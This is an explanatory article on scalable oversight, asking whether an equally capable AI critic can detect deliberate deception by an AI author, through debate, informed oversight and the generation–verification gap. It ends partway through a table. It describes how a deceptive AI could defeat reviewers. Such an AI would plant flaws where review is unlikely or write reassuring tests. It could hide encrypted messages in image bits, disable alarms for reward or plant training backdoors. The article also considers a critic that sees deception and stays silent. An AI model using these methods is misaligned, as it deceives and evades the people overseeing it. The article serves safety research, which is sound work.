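# Whether an equally capable AI critic can detect deception by another AI

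## What it means for an AI to review work it did not write

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Many of its proposals give part of the checking to a second AI, which reviews the first AI's work and reports any problems. This is easiest to defend when the second AI is more capable and the first has made an honest mistake. Researchers disagree about the harder case, in which the two are equally capable and the first has deliberately hidden something.

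Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to rewrite its payment code, and the agent returns four thousand changed lines, passing tests and a clear description. The agent is the *author* of the work (research papers also call it the policy, the prover or the generator). The *critic* is a second AI that had no part in writing the change and reads it to report flaws. The *judge* is whoever decides. In this example, the judge is an engineer with an hour free, who reads the description, the critic's comments and perhaps a tenth of the code; in experiments it is often a weaker AI model. If one of the four thousand lines copies card numbers to an outside server, the engineer probably won't find out unless the critic reports it. Someone reviewing a forty-page research plan is in much the same position.

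### Why developers want a second AI

Software companies already work this way, mostly because of volume. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally wait for review before they go in, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments fell from about 39% to about 21%.

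Reversals of merged changes did not become more common, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary bugs but much less so about deception, because reviewers don't reverse a change over a defect they haven't noticed.

The company was an unusually eager adopter, but other organisations do this too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. AI developers also use AI to review AI-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of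 the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged.

A firm that worries about a cheap model's code can have a stronger model review it. The developer of the strongest model cannot do this, and a developer with a stronger model in reserve would need some reason to trust that model. The remaining reviewers are people, weaker models with a better claim to trust, and other copies of the same model. Review by an equally capable model is already ordinary at the frontier. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that the code generator and code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, are the same underlying model given different tasks, and that they expect the intelligence of both to rise in parallel.

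### What "equally capable" can mean

Two models are equally capable in the loosest sense if they get the same scores on general benchmarks, but they can still differ a good deal as critics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models on solutions whose errors experts had marked. The ranking of OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at naming the error was reversed between coding and scientific reasoning. A model that matches its critic on average may therefore be well ahead of it in the one domain where it chooses to deceive.

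A stricter sense requires the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Author and critic are then two copies of one model, so neither is ahead in any domain, but they presumably share blind spots. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, gives a hint of this. It reports that pairs of AI reviewers raised the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. Overlap in what reviewers find is only indirect evidence of overlap in what they miss, but it suggests that a second AI review is less independent than a second human one, with a second copy of the same model as the extreme case.

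In the strictest sense, an equally capable reviewer also has the same information as the author. A copy of the author that sees only the finished payment code lacks the author's instructions, abandoned drafts and reasoning. Such gaps matter even in routine work. Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could also read the whole codebase and run programs. The better-informed reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

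A judge can also lack information without lacking skill, or the reverse, and results obtained with one kind of gap may not carry over to the other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge. In some tasks, only the two AIs could read a relevant article, and the judge did better after hearing them argue than when it answered alone without the article. In others, the judge saw the same material but was a weaker model, and the argument gave it a small advantage or none. A description of an experiment whose critic is "equal" to the author therefore needs to specify in what respect they are equal and what information the critic has.

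### Error and deception

An author who makes an honest error does not know about the flaw, whereas a deceptive author knows that the work is false, harmful or not what the user asked for, and presents it as sound. The faulty line of code may be identical either way. Trębacz and colleagues include both cases when they write of AI code introducing vulnerabilities "whether accidentally or intentionally".

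An equally capable critic may find deception easier to recognise than an honest error, but harder to locate. Honest errors tend to occur where the author lacks competence, and a copy of the author lacks it in the same places, so it may miss them. A deceptive author understands the flaw it plants, so a copy should have the skill to recognise it if it examines the right line with the right question in mind. But the author chooses where to put the flaw. It can consider several places, pick the one a reviewer is least likely to examine, and write reassuring tests around it. A critic's catch rate on accidental bugs is an average over the places where those bugs happen to occur, but a deceiver needs only one place where the rate is low.

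Much of the encouraging evidence is hard to use here because the errors did not come from a deceptive AI. Anthropic estimates in retrospect that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but those bugs were mistakes by engineers who wanted the service to work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) comes a little closer to testing deception, because people inserted bugs into code on purpose. CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4, caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. However, the people who inserted them had no copy of CriticGPT to practise against. Recchia and colleagues similarly caution that the mix of errors in their own data may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

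Trębacz and colleagues want to know whether Codex is learning to game its own reviewer, but they concede that no clean direct measurement exists. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer's comments led to a code change. This happened 46% of the time on work written entirely by Codex and 53% of the time on human work, which they interpret as roughly similar effectiveness. That may be right, but a deception the reviewer missed would have drawn no comment, so it would not appear in either figure.

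### Suspecting, locating and convincing

"The critic detected the deception" can mean three different things. The critic may *suspect* the work, meaning it rates the work as probably unsound. It may *locate* the flaw by naming the line or step and explaining what is wrong with it. Or it may *convince* the judge, who has also heard from the author, to decide correctly. Published results often establish only one of these, and much confusion comes from reading a result about suspicion as if it were about the judge's decision.

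Recchia and colleagues tested separately whether a model could label a worked solution as correct or flawed and whether it could identify the same error that a human expert had identified. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and GPT-4o did about equally well at labelling, but GPT-4o was clearly worse than the other two at identifying the error. This comparison between models is more reliable than a comparison of scores across the two tasks, because the tasks use different metrics. Labelling uses the F1 score, which combines the share of solutions marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct solutions that the model found, while error identification uses plain accuracy.

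Their hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons, so the conclusion did not reveal the fault. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, against 26% for the human baseline. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. But a flaw will probably still be harder to locate when the conclusion looks fine, and a competent deceiver will make sure that it does.

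A critic that has located something, or half located it, still has to decide whether to speak. Trębacz and colleagues write down the quantity that a deployed reviewer should try to make as large as possible:

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

A critic should make a comment only when *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* is positive, where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the time a correct comment saves, *V* is the time a person needs to check it, and *F* is the harm a false alarm does, measured in hours. In an invented example, a critic is 20% sure it has found a bug that would take ten hours to repair later. Checking the comment takes an hour, and a false alarm does two hours' worth of harm by wearing out engineers' patience. The result is 2 − 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the critic should withhold the comment. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, and OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch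 rate in exchange for comments that engineers would trust. But if the critic suspects code of stealing card numbers, and a correct comment would save a thousand hours, it should make the comment even when it is only 1% sure. A critic tuned for ordinary bugs may therefore fail to report rare cases of suspected sabotage.

Whether a critic can convince the judge depends partly on how easily the judge can confirm the flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine-looking, one-line change to a live service that would normally have been approved quickly. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's login checks. The engineer agreed, fixed it, and said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. This is the best case for a critic because the flaw was hard to find but easy to confirm. When the judge cannot confirm a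 point, it can be persuaded whether or not the point is true. When Kenton and colleagues let a single AI adviser pick its own answer and argue for it, the weaker judge was as ready to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right.

### Two ideas that pull in opposite directions

Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a couple of minutes, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. This is an example of the *generation–verification gap*, the difference between how well a system produces correct work and how well it recognises it.

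*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measures the difference between suspecting that an answer is flawed and locating the flaw. It compares three quantities. G is the average quality of a model's answers. D is the quality of the answers the model picks when it writes many for each question and chooses the one it rates highest. If D is higher than G, the model recognises better work than it typically produces. C is the quality of the picks when the choice depends instead on how serious a flaw the model can state in each answer, with a human checking that the flaw is real. If C is lower than D, the model can tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why.

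Sudoku makes the critic look more capable than it is, though, because the 27 checks cover all the rules and everything that matters is on the page. The claim "This payment code does nothing harmful" covers every input the code will ever receive, and no list of checks settles it.

*Private knowledge* is what an author knows about its work that the work itself does not show, such as how it came about and what it is for. Suppose a forger replaces one page of a three-hundred-page ledger. An examiner with the same training and instruments has to search all three hundred pages, but the forger could point to the false page, if anyone could make him answer, because he replaced it. Researchers call the problem of getting such knowledge to an overseer *informed oversight*. Some of it may exist only as *latent knowledge*, which a model uses internally but never states.

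### Where the views part

Some people think the critic has the advantage because a deception has to survive every objection, so the critic needs only one good one. They add that a debate game can get an AI to look for that objection by rewarding it when the judge sides with it. Others think the AI that wrote the work has the advantage because it chooses where to hide the flaw, knows things the critic does not, and can make the work too long for anyone to find the flaw in time. A third group doubts that the critic will oppose the author at all, because a critic as capable as the author, with similar training and perhaps similar aims, may see the deception and not report it.

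Theory and experiment can address much of this disagreement. They can test whether models judge work better than they produce it, and whether any such advantage holds up in a long argument where a single false step decides the outcome. They can also examine whether a copy of the author knows what the author knows and, if it does not, whether questioning the author or reading its internal states can reveal the missing knowledge. A third question is what a critic does after it finds deception if the author it would report is a copy of itself.

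## The view that critics have the advantage

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then on OpenAI's safety team, made the best-known case for the critic in 2018, when they proposed training AIs by having them debate each other. Their proposal depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a critic doesn't have to be more capable than another AI to expose its deception.

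### How the debate game works

A single game has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters see a question, such as "Is this payment code safe to install?"
2. Each debater gives its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

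In a debate over whether a piece of work is sound, the debater defending the work is the author and its opponent is the critic. A developer would train one model to play both sides against itself over a great many games. Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that people could not judge all the games, so a second model would learn to predict human verdicts and score the games in their place.

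The rules help the critic in two ways. It wins if it shows that even one of the author's arguments is false, whereas in school debating a speaker loses marks for leaving an opponent's points unanswered. If the author gives twelve reasons why the payment code is safe, the critic can ignore eleven of them. The author also can't switch to another argument after one is refuted, because a debater who does so loses.

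Irving gives the example of a debate over which of two AIs has written the better book. One hides a subtle, malicious argument in the middle of 300 pages. Its opponent can win just by pointing to that passage. An AI that expects this does better to leave such a passage out, so the critic can influence what the author writes before objecting to anything.

He also describes how a debate can expose a liar. In a trial run, two people who knew quantum computing argued before a judge who did not. They disagreed about whether a quantum computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A crude liar might give a false definition, but the opponent can refer the judge to Wikipedia. A more careful liar accepts the definitions and claims that a suitable algorithm exists. When the opponent asks to see it, the liar has to invent one, because no such algorithm is known. The opponent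 can then trace the invented algorithm to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

Debate needs two sides of about equal strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of one model meet this requirement automatically. The game also has to be zero-sum. Irving and his colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but the two could then earn the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other.

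### What a judge could decide in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei support their claim with an analogy from computational complexity, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge is a computer with limited time. Working alone, it can solve the problems in *P*, such as adding up a column of figures. A problem is in P if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*.

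A judge who is shown an answer with evidence for it can handle the problems in *NP*, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, it may be very hard to work out whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match, but the judge can check a finished colouring border by border.

A judge who watches two perfect debaters can decide any problem in *PSPACE*, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 60 moves in a board game. With 30 legal moves at each turn, the game could go in more than 10⁸⁸ different ways, too many for the judge to examine. But one debater can play White and the other Black. If White has a forced win, the debater playing White will win whatever Black does, so the judge only has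 to know the rules and watch one game.

In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3 \cdots V(q, x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = 1$$

Here *x*₁, *x*₃ and so on are the statements of the debater arguing for "yes", *x*₂, *x*₄ and so on are the opponent's replies, and *V* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning "yes". The formula means that there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge is convinced. It describes NP with only *x*₁, and PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem. When the true answer is "no", the formula is false, so the opponent has a winning reply to any opening statement by the debater lying for "yes".

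In this precise sense, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the winning reply, but a real critic may miss it. Computer scientists also have not proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or that NP is larger than P, although most believe both.

### Narrowing a false claim to one number

A debate about prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves) shows how a critic can expose a lie in an argument too long for the judge to check. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Suppose the author claims there are 82,026. The judge cannot count them all but can test whether a single number is prime.

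The critic asks the author how many primes are in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 for the lower half and 38,635 for the upper half. The author's figures have to add up to 82,026, so at least one of them must be false. If the author gives 43,390 and 38,636, the critic, which knows the true counts, picks the upper half and asks the author to divide that claim in the same way. Every halving leaves the author defending a false claim about a range half as long. After 20 halvings the range contains one number, and the author is claiming, for instance, that it is prime when it isn't. The judge can check this by trying the 172 primes below 1,024 as divisors.

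The debate's advantage over checking every number grows with the size of the problem. No computer could check all the numbers below 2²⁰⁰, but the debate would take only 200 halvings. However, the critic needs to know the true count in each half. If it knew only that the total was wrong, it would have to guess which half to pick. If the author always put the whole error in one half, a guessing critic would reach the false number in a debate of 20 halvings only about once in a million tries.

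Irving and his colleagues point out that this simple method fails when the steps involve chance. Suppose an author claims to have simulated a year in a factory where machines break down at random. It could choose the breakdowns so that each day looks plausible but the year as a whole is implausibly lucky. The critic then couldn't point to any single day as false. It could sometimes find a statistic that exposes the trick, but the researchers doubt that one always exists.

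### The first experiments

Language models in 2018 were too weak for serious debates, so the three researchers tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, to a judge, a small neural network that had seen none of the image. The judge then decided which digit the image showed. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

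The researchers trained the judge on random pixels. They did not train the debaters, which chose each move through a search that tried 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge throughout. This made their play close to perfect. The table shows how often the judge reached the correct digit.

| Pixels shown | Picked at random | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
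|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit before the first move produced most of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. Suppose the image is a 7 and the liar has committed to 1. The honest debater can reveal ink at the left end of the top bar, where a 1 has none. A liar who has not committed can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then support whichever wrong digit fits them best. Commitment also made judging easier, because the judge compared only the two claimed digits instead of all ten. However, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded.

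The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the image was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. The researchers think this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink. A critic reviewing software has the same difficulty when the fault is a missing security check, because there is no particular line to point to.

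The researchers also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Both debaters saw the photograph, talked freely to the judge and could each reveal one pixel. In one example, the honest player claims that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument continues until a single pixel can decide it. The researchers found it "extremely difficult to lie" in informal play, but they did not run a formal experiment.

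In these games, both debaters had the same information, and the judge could rely completely on the final piece of evidence. These two conditions rarely hold together outside the laboratory. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that debate assumes that judging is easier than debating, and that he did not know how far this was true. If a judge has to be about as capable as the debaters, developers first need a judge they can trust, which is much the same problem that debate was meant to solve.

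The critic may also need to commit to one objection. If a proof is thousands of pages long, the critic could object to one step after another until the judge gives up. Irving and his colleagues would require the critic to name the *first* mistake. The critic then accepts every earlier step, and the proof's author can use those steps to defend the disputed one.

### Whether checking is easier in general

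Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most domains, and that this gives a person with AI help an advantage over a "similarly smart" AI author. As evidence, he listed NP problems, sports in which spectators can tell who is ahead, phones that buyers can compare but could not build, and employers who assess staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working.

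His most detailed case is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Even so, when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers did better than that, but their agreement doesn't show that they can detect deception, because most of the papers were presumably honest and two committees can also agree on a paper when both have missed a planted flaw.

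In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledges that evaluating something is sometimes harder than producing it. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell that some scrambled data contains one. He argues that such exceptions matter only if they include the tasks people want AI to do, and he does not think academic research is an exception.

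In his 2022 essay, Leike also makes two concessions that matter more for deception. The first is that an adversary can make work harder to evaluate than usual. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in another model merely by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would pass the training code. Leike also doubts that checking keeps its advantage when the reviewer cannot safely run the code. Rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it. This second concession is a large one, because code from an untrusted AI is one of the main things a critic would have to review.

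### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the general rule that verification is easier than generation comes from a biased sample of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that NP is by definition roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so verification naturally looks easy there. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

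Some commenters replied that this compares two different jobs, because the author writes one program of its own choosing while the verifier must handle any program. The verifier could instead demand a proof that the program stops, and reject anything it cannot follow. Another commenter gave the example that multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard. The same solution works here, because the check is easy if the author must also supply the primes.

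A defender of Wentworth's position answered that rejecting confusing work doesn't catch a deceptive author, because such an author will look for work that seems easy to check and passes inspection. The defender also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers aren't expected to find every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

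The reply to this contains the best argument for the critic in the exchange. The commenter accepted that an attacker can concentrate on one hiding place while a defender has to cover them all, but argued that overseers can divide the defender's work. An AI critic searches for security holes, and the judge only has to check any it reports, which is usually quick. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Even a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

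The contest suggests that a critic who has located a flaw can convince the judge, but it provides no evidence that an equally capable critic will locate the flaw. Wentworth's defender added that people would rarely notice the tricks that are hardest to recognise, so a shortage of known examples proves little. The commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about security holes by trying the attack. Someone else asked what happens when the critic reports nothing. Fixing the problems a critic finds improves the code, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust the critic when it finally reports no problems.

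Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he argues that people often don't know what to check. He thinks most things in his house could cheaply have been better, in ways he didn't think to look for when he bought them. In the discussion he adds the example of a hundred people each building one part of a product. If the product fails, a worker may still be unable to tell whether their part caused the failure. He also mentions hiring a contractor to write code, where stating exactly what the code should do, in a form that a computer can verify, may take as long as writing it.

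One commenter replied that some of these examples concern people who don't know what they want, which is a different problem from failing to spot a flaw. A critic can't solve it by being good at finding faults. The contractor example holds up better because, as another commenter explained, people who write code can stay within methods they understand, whereas people who check it have to deal with whatever methods the writer chose.

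Training can make this worse. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that rewarding an AI for work that looks good to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Debate's supporters can answer that training improves the critic along with the author, but this helps only if the critic learns to find new tricks as fast as the author invents them.

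### Tasks that favour each side

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with doing them. A team needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet that someone thinks up in seconds may take years of trials to test.

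Adding a critic makes some of these cases easier to judge. If one statement in the essay is false, the critic can point it out, and the judge can look up that statement instead of checking them all. The critic can do little to help the judge assess the diet, since neither side has a fact to cite until someone runs the trial. The website is a mixed case, because a visitor can see that it works but not what else its code does.

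The critic therefore does best when a false claim implies some smaller false claim that the judge can check, as in the prime-counting debate. The author has the advantage when the claim is that something is absent. One commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post gave the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Even if the plan contains none, no one can quickly prove that by reading it.

Developers can make the critic's job easier before the author starts work. Wei notes that an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to check, and that thorough tests do much the same for code. But an author that knows the tests can put its flaw in code they don't cover. Restricting the form of the work may be more useful. Many websites accept only simple formatting marks from visitors, because it is hard to check that arbitrary web code is harmless. A company could similarly require an AI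 author to write short, plain functions and reject any that the critic cannot follow. The company would lose some good code, but the author would have fewer places to hide a flaw.

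## The view that authors have the advantage

In a 2016 blog post, two years before he helped propose debate, Paul Christiano described a difficulty that any critic would face, which he called the *informed oversight* problem. An overseer, acting as both critic and judge, scores an author's work, and training teaches the author to do whatever scores well. Christiano argued that even an overseer somewhat smarter than the author can miss something the author noticed while working, so the author may earn a high score for work the overseer would reject if it knew more. If he is right, there is no reason to expect an equally capable critic to do better.

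### What an overseer has to know

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an explanatory page on the problem, states the requirement more exactly. Oversight is adequate when an author that wants the highest score from the overseer does its best to produce work that is actually good. Some scores can be inaccurate, as long as the author cannot tell in advance which work the overseer will overrate. An overseer that makes many unpredictable mistakes may be adequate, but one mistake that the author can predict and repeatedly exploit is enough to spoil the training.

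Christiano's main example is plagiarism. A developer asks an author for an original critical analysis and gives it a large library. The author can read several books and work out its own argument, or it can copy a good analysis from an obscure book and change the wording. The overseer can tell whether the argument is sound and the prose clear, probably better than the author can, but it has time to look at only a small fraction of the library. So it will give the copy a high score, perhaps higher than original work would have earned. Copying also takes less effort, so training will teach the author to copy.

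Extra intelligence does little to help this overseer, because it doesn't know which book the author took off the shelf. Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2016) describe a similar case in which a system writes novels. The system might disguise a stolen novel with a simple rewriting rule that defeats a text search, although a person comparing the two novels side by side would see the match. The overseer can easily confirm such a fault once it has the right book, but it has little hope of finding that book.

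The same thing can happen when the stakes are higher. If an AI defends a computer network and is rewarded whenever nobody seems to have broken in, it gets the same reward for disabling the alarms as for stopping the attackers. An overseer may see every command the AI sends and still not know that one of them disables an alarm.

### The oracle model

Christiano also put the problem in an abstract form that counts only the number of queries made to an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query in one step. Nobody can predict its answers without asking. The version below uses illustrative numbers that are not Christiano's.

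This oracle answers two kinds of query. Given a long string *y*, it returns *f*(*y*), a string of 20 bits (zeros and ones). Given a 20-bit string *x* and a 160-bit string *z*, it returns *g*(*x*, *z*), which is always some *y* with *f*(*y*) = *x*. The developer gives the author an *x* and wants the author to find a *y* with *f*(*y*) = *x* by trying one *y* after another. Using *g* is cheating, like copying a finished essay from the library.

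| Job | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Finding *y* by honest search | about 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 |
| Cheating, with any *z* | 1 |
| Checking that *f*(*y*) = *x* | 1 |
| Recognising a cheat from *y* alone | up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Recognising a cheat from the author's query log | 0 |

About one in 2²⁰ honest attempts succeeds, which gives the first figure. The cheat passes the overseer's check because its *y* does satisfy *f*(*y*) = *x*. To tell from *y* alone that the author cheated, the overseer has to try one *z* after another until the oracle returns that same *y*. At a billion billion queries a second, trying every *z* would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. But an overseer with a log of the author's queries can see that the author used *g*.

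If the overseer makes a thousand times as many queries as an honest author, or about 2³⁰, its chance of finding the right *z* is about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Even a million times as many would make no practical difference. A constant factor of extra ability does not close a gap of this kind, but access to how the author made the work does. On this model, a developer choosing a critic should worry less about whether it is slightly weaker or stronger than the author and more about whether it can see what the author did.

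Real logs are less complete than the one in the model. The software that runs an AI coding agent can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs. Those records would show copying from a file, but not from a book the agent memorised in training, because it can reproduce the book without looking anything up.

### How hard plagiarism is to catch in practice

The oracle model is a worst case because *y* carries no trace of the *z* behind it, whereas copied text usually carries traces that a good search can use. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to search 100,000 papers for the sources of 200 plagiarised ones. Language models had written each plagiarised paper by merging two to four real papers. The best system found 85% of the sources within its first ten suggestions and 96% within its first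 hundred. It searched with each sentence of the suspicious paper separately, which worked better than searching with longer passages.

This is strong evidence against the plagiarism example taken literally, because the critic doesn't have to read the library. But every paper in the competition was plagiarised, so it didn't test whether the systems could tell plagiarised papers from original ones, and all the sources were in the collection. The organisers also preferred papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, and a determined plagiarist would try to remove those traces.

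Plagiarised ideas are harder to detect than copied sentences. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. In 12 of 50 documents (24%), the experts judged that the method was copied wholly or in large part from earlier papers without credit, and those papers' authors confirmed it. The count was 18 when it included cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the original authors. In an earlier study, experts who were not looking for plagiarism had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

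In the system behind 40 of these documents, author and critic were the same model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After writing a proposal, the model searched an academic database for up to 100 related papers, picked the ten closest and compared each with the proposal. This check discarded only about 1% of proposals, and the experts later found copied methods in some that had passed.

The failure may lie in the search, the comparison or both. Nothing suggests that the copying was deliberate, so these may be honest errors. Newer models would presumably search better. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused). They concluded that the automated detectors they tried, including the commercial service Turnitin, were inadequate for catching these too.

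So Christiano's example fits only some kinds of plagiarism. A critic has a good chance of catching a copy that preserves wording or numbers if it can search a collection containing the source. It is less likely to catch plagiarism when the author has taken only the idea, or when the source could be anywhere.

### When only the fault has a short proof

Even sudoku, which seemed to favour the checker, can favour the author. Arbital describes an author that solves a puzzle with many solutions and hands over only some of the filled squares. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will usually differ from the author's, so it cannot easily tell whether the author's squares belong to any complete solution. A simple remedy in this case is to reward the author for handing over the remaining squares.

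The remedy fails when the author is supposed to leave something out. Taylor describes a system that draws pictures of cats and a critic that must check that the pictures carry no secret messages. The lowest-order bits of each pixel barely affect the picture and ought to be random. The author can replace them with a message encrypted so that only an outside accomplice can read it. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so even a more intelligent critic cannot detect it.

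A comment on the Arbital page explains the difference. An author with a full sudoku solution has a short proof that its work is good, and a developer can easily get it to reveal the proof. An author whose cat pictures contain no hidden message has no such proof. If there is a message, the message and how it was hidden are a short proof of the fault, but a guilty author has every reason to conceal them. The overseer could try to make the author choose the bits in a provably random way. That might work for cat pictures, but the Arbital page expresses doubt that it would carry over to very different problems, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for four thousand lines of payment code.

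Debate relies on the critic to supply the argument against the work. The critic can do so only if it knows that argument, and in these cases the author may be the only one who knows it.

### Why rewarding explanations can backfire

An overseer that refused any work it did not understand would lose part of what makes a capable author useful, because some work succeeds for reasons that are hard to discover. A reviewer also can't sort work neatly into what it understands and what it doesn't. For example, it may foresee only some of the consequences of a large code change, and it can't list the ones it has missed.

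It is also hard for a second AI to explain the author's work on the author's behalf. Christiano notes that a model only has to use its internal representations, whereas a second model has to work out what they mean. Training keeps a representation if it leads to good answers, whether or not anyone could put it into words. His later essay *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading the forecast from one corner. The rest of the table may contain accurate beliefs about other things, but the rows are unlabeled. An observer soon learns that the forecasts are good, but working out why is an additional problem that may be much harder than finding the program was.

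A copy of the author would have the same representations as the author, but a commenter on a *proposal for an implementable toy model of informed oversight* thought copies would still need better tools for seeing inside a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to build a tool that determines whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

That leaves the author's own explanations. Christiano considered rewarding the author with the overseer's score plus a bonus for how informative the author's explanation is. This can go wrong in two opposite ways. In an invented example, code with a hidden backdoor scores 9 because it looks excellent, but scores 0 if the author discloses the backdoor. Sound code scores 7. Explaining the sound code gives the overseer one useful fact, and disclosing the backdoor gives it three. The table shows the author's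 total reward for different bonuses.

| What the author does | Bonus of 1 per fact | Bonus of 3 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a backdoor and hides it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Writes sound code and explains it | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Plants a backdoor and discloses it | 3 | 9 | 30 |

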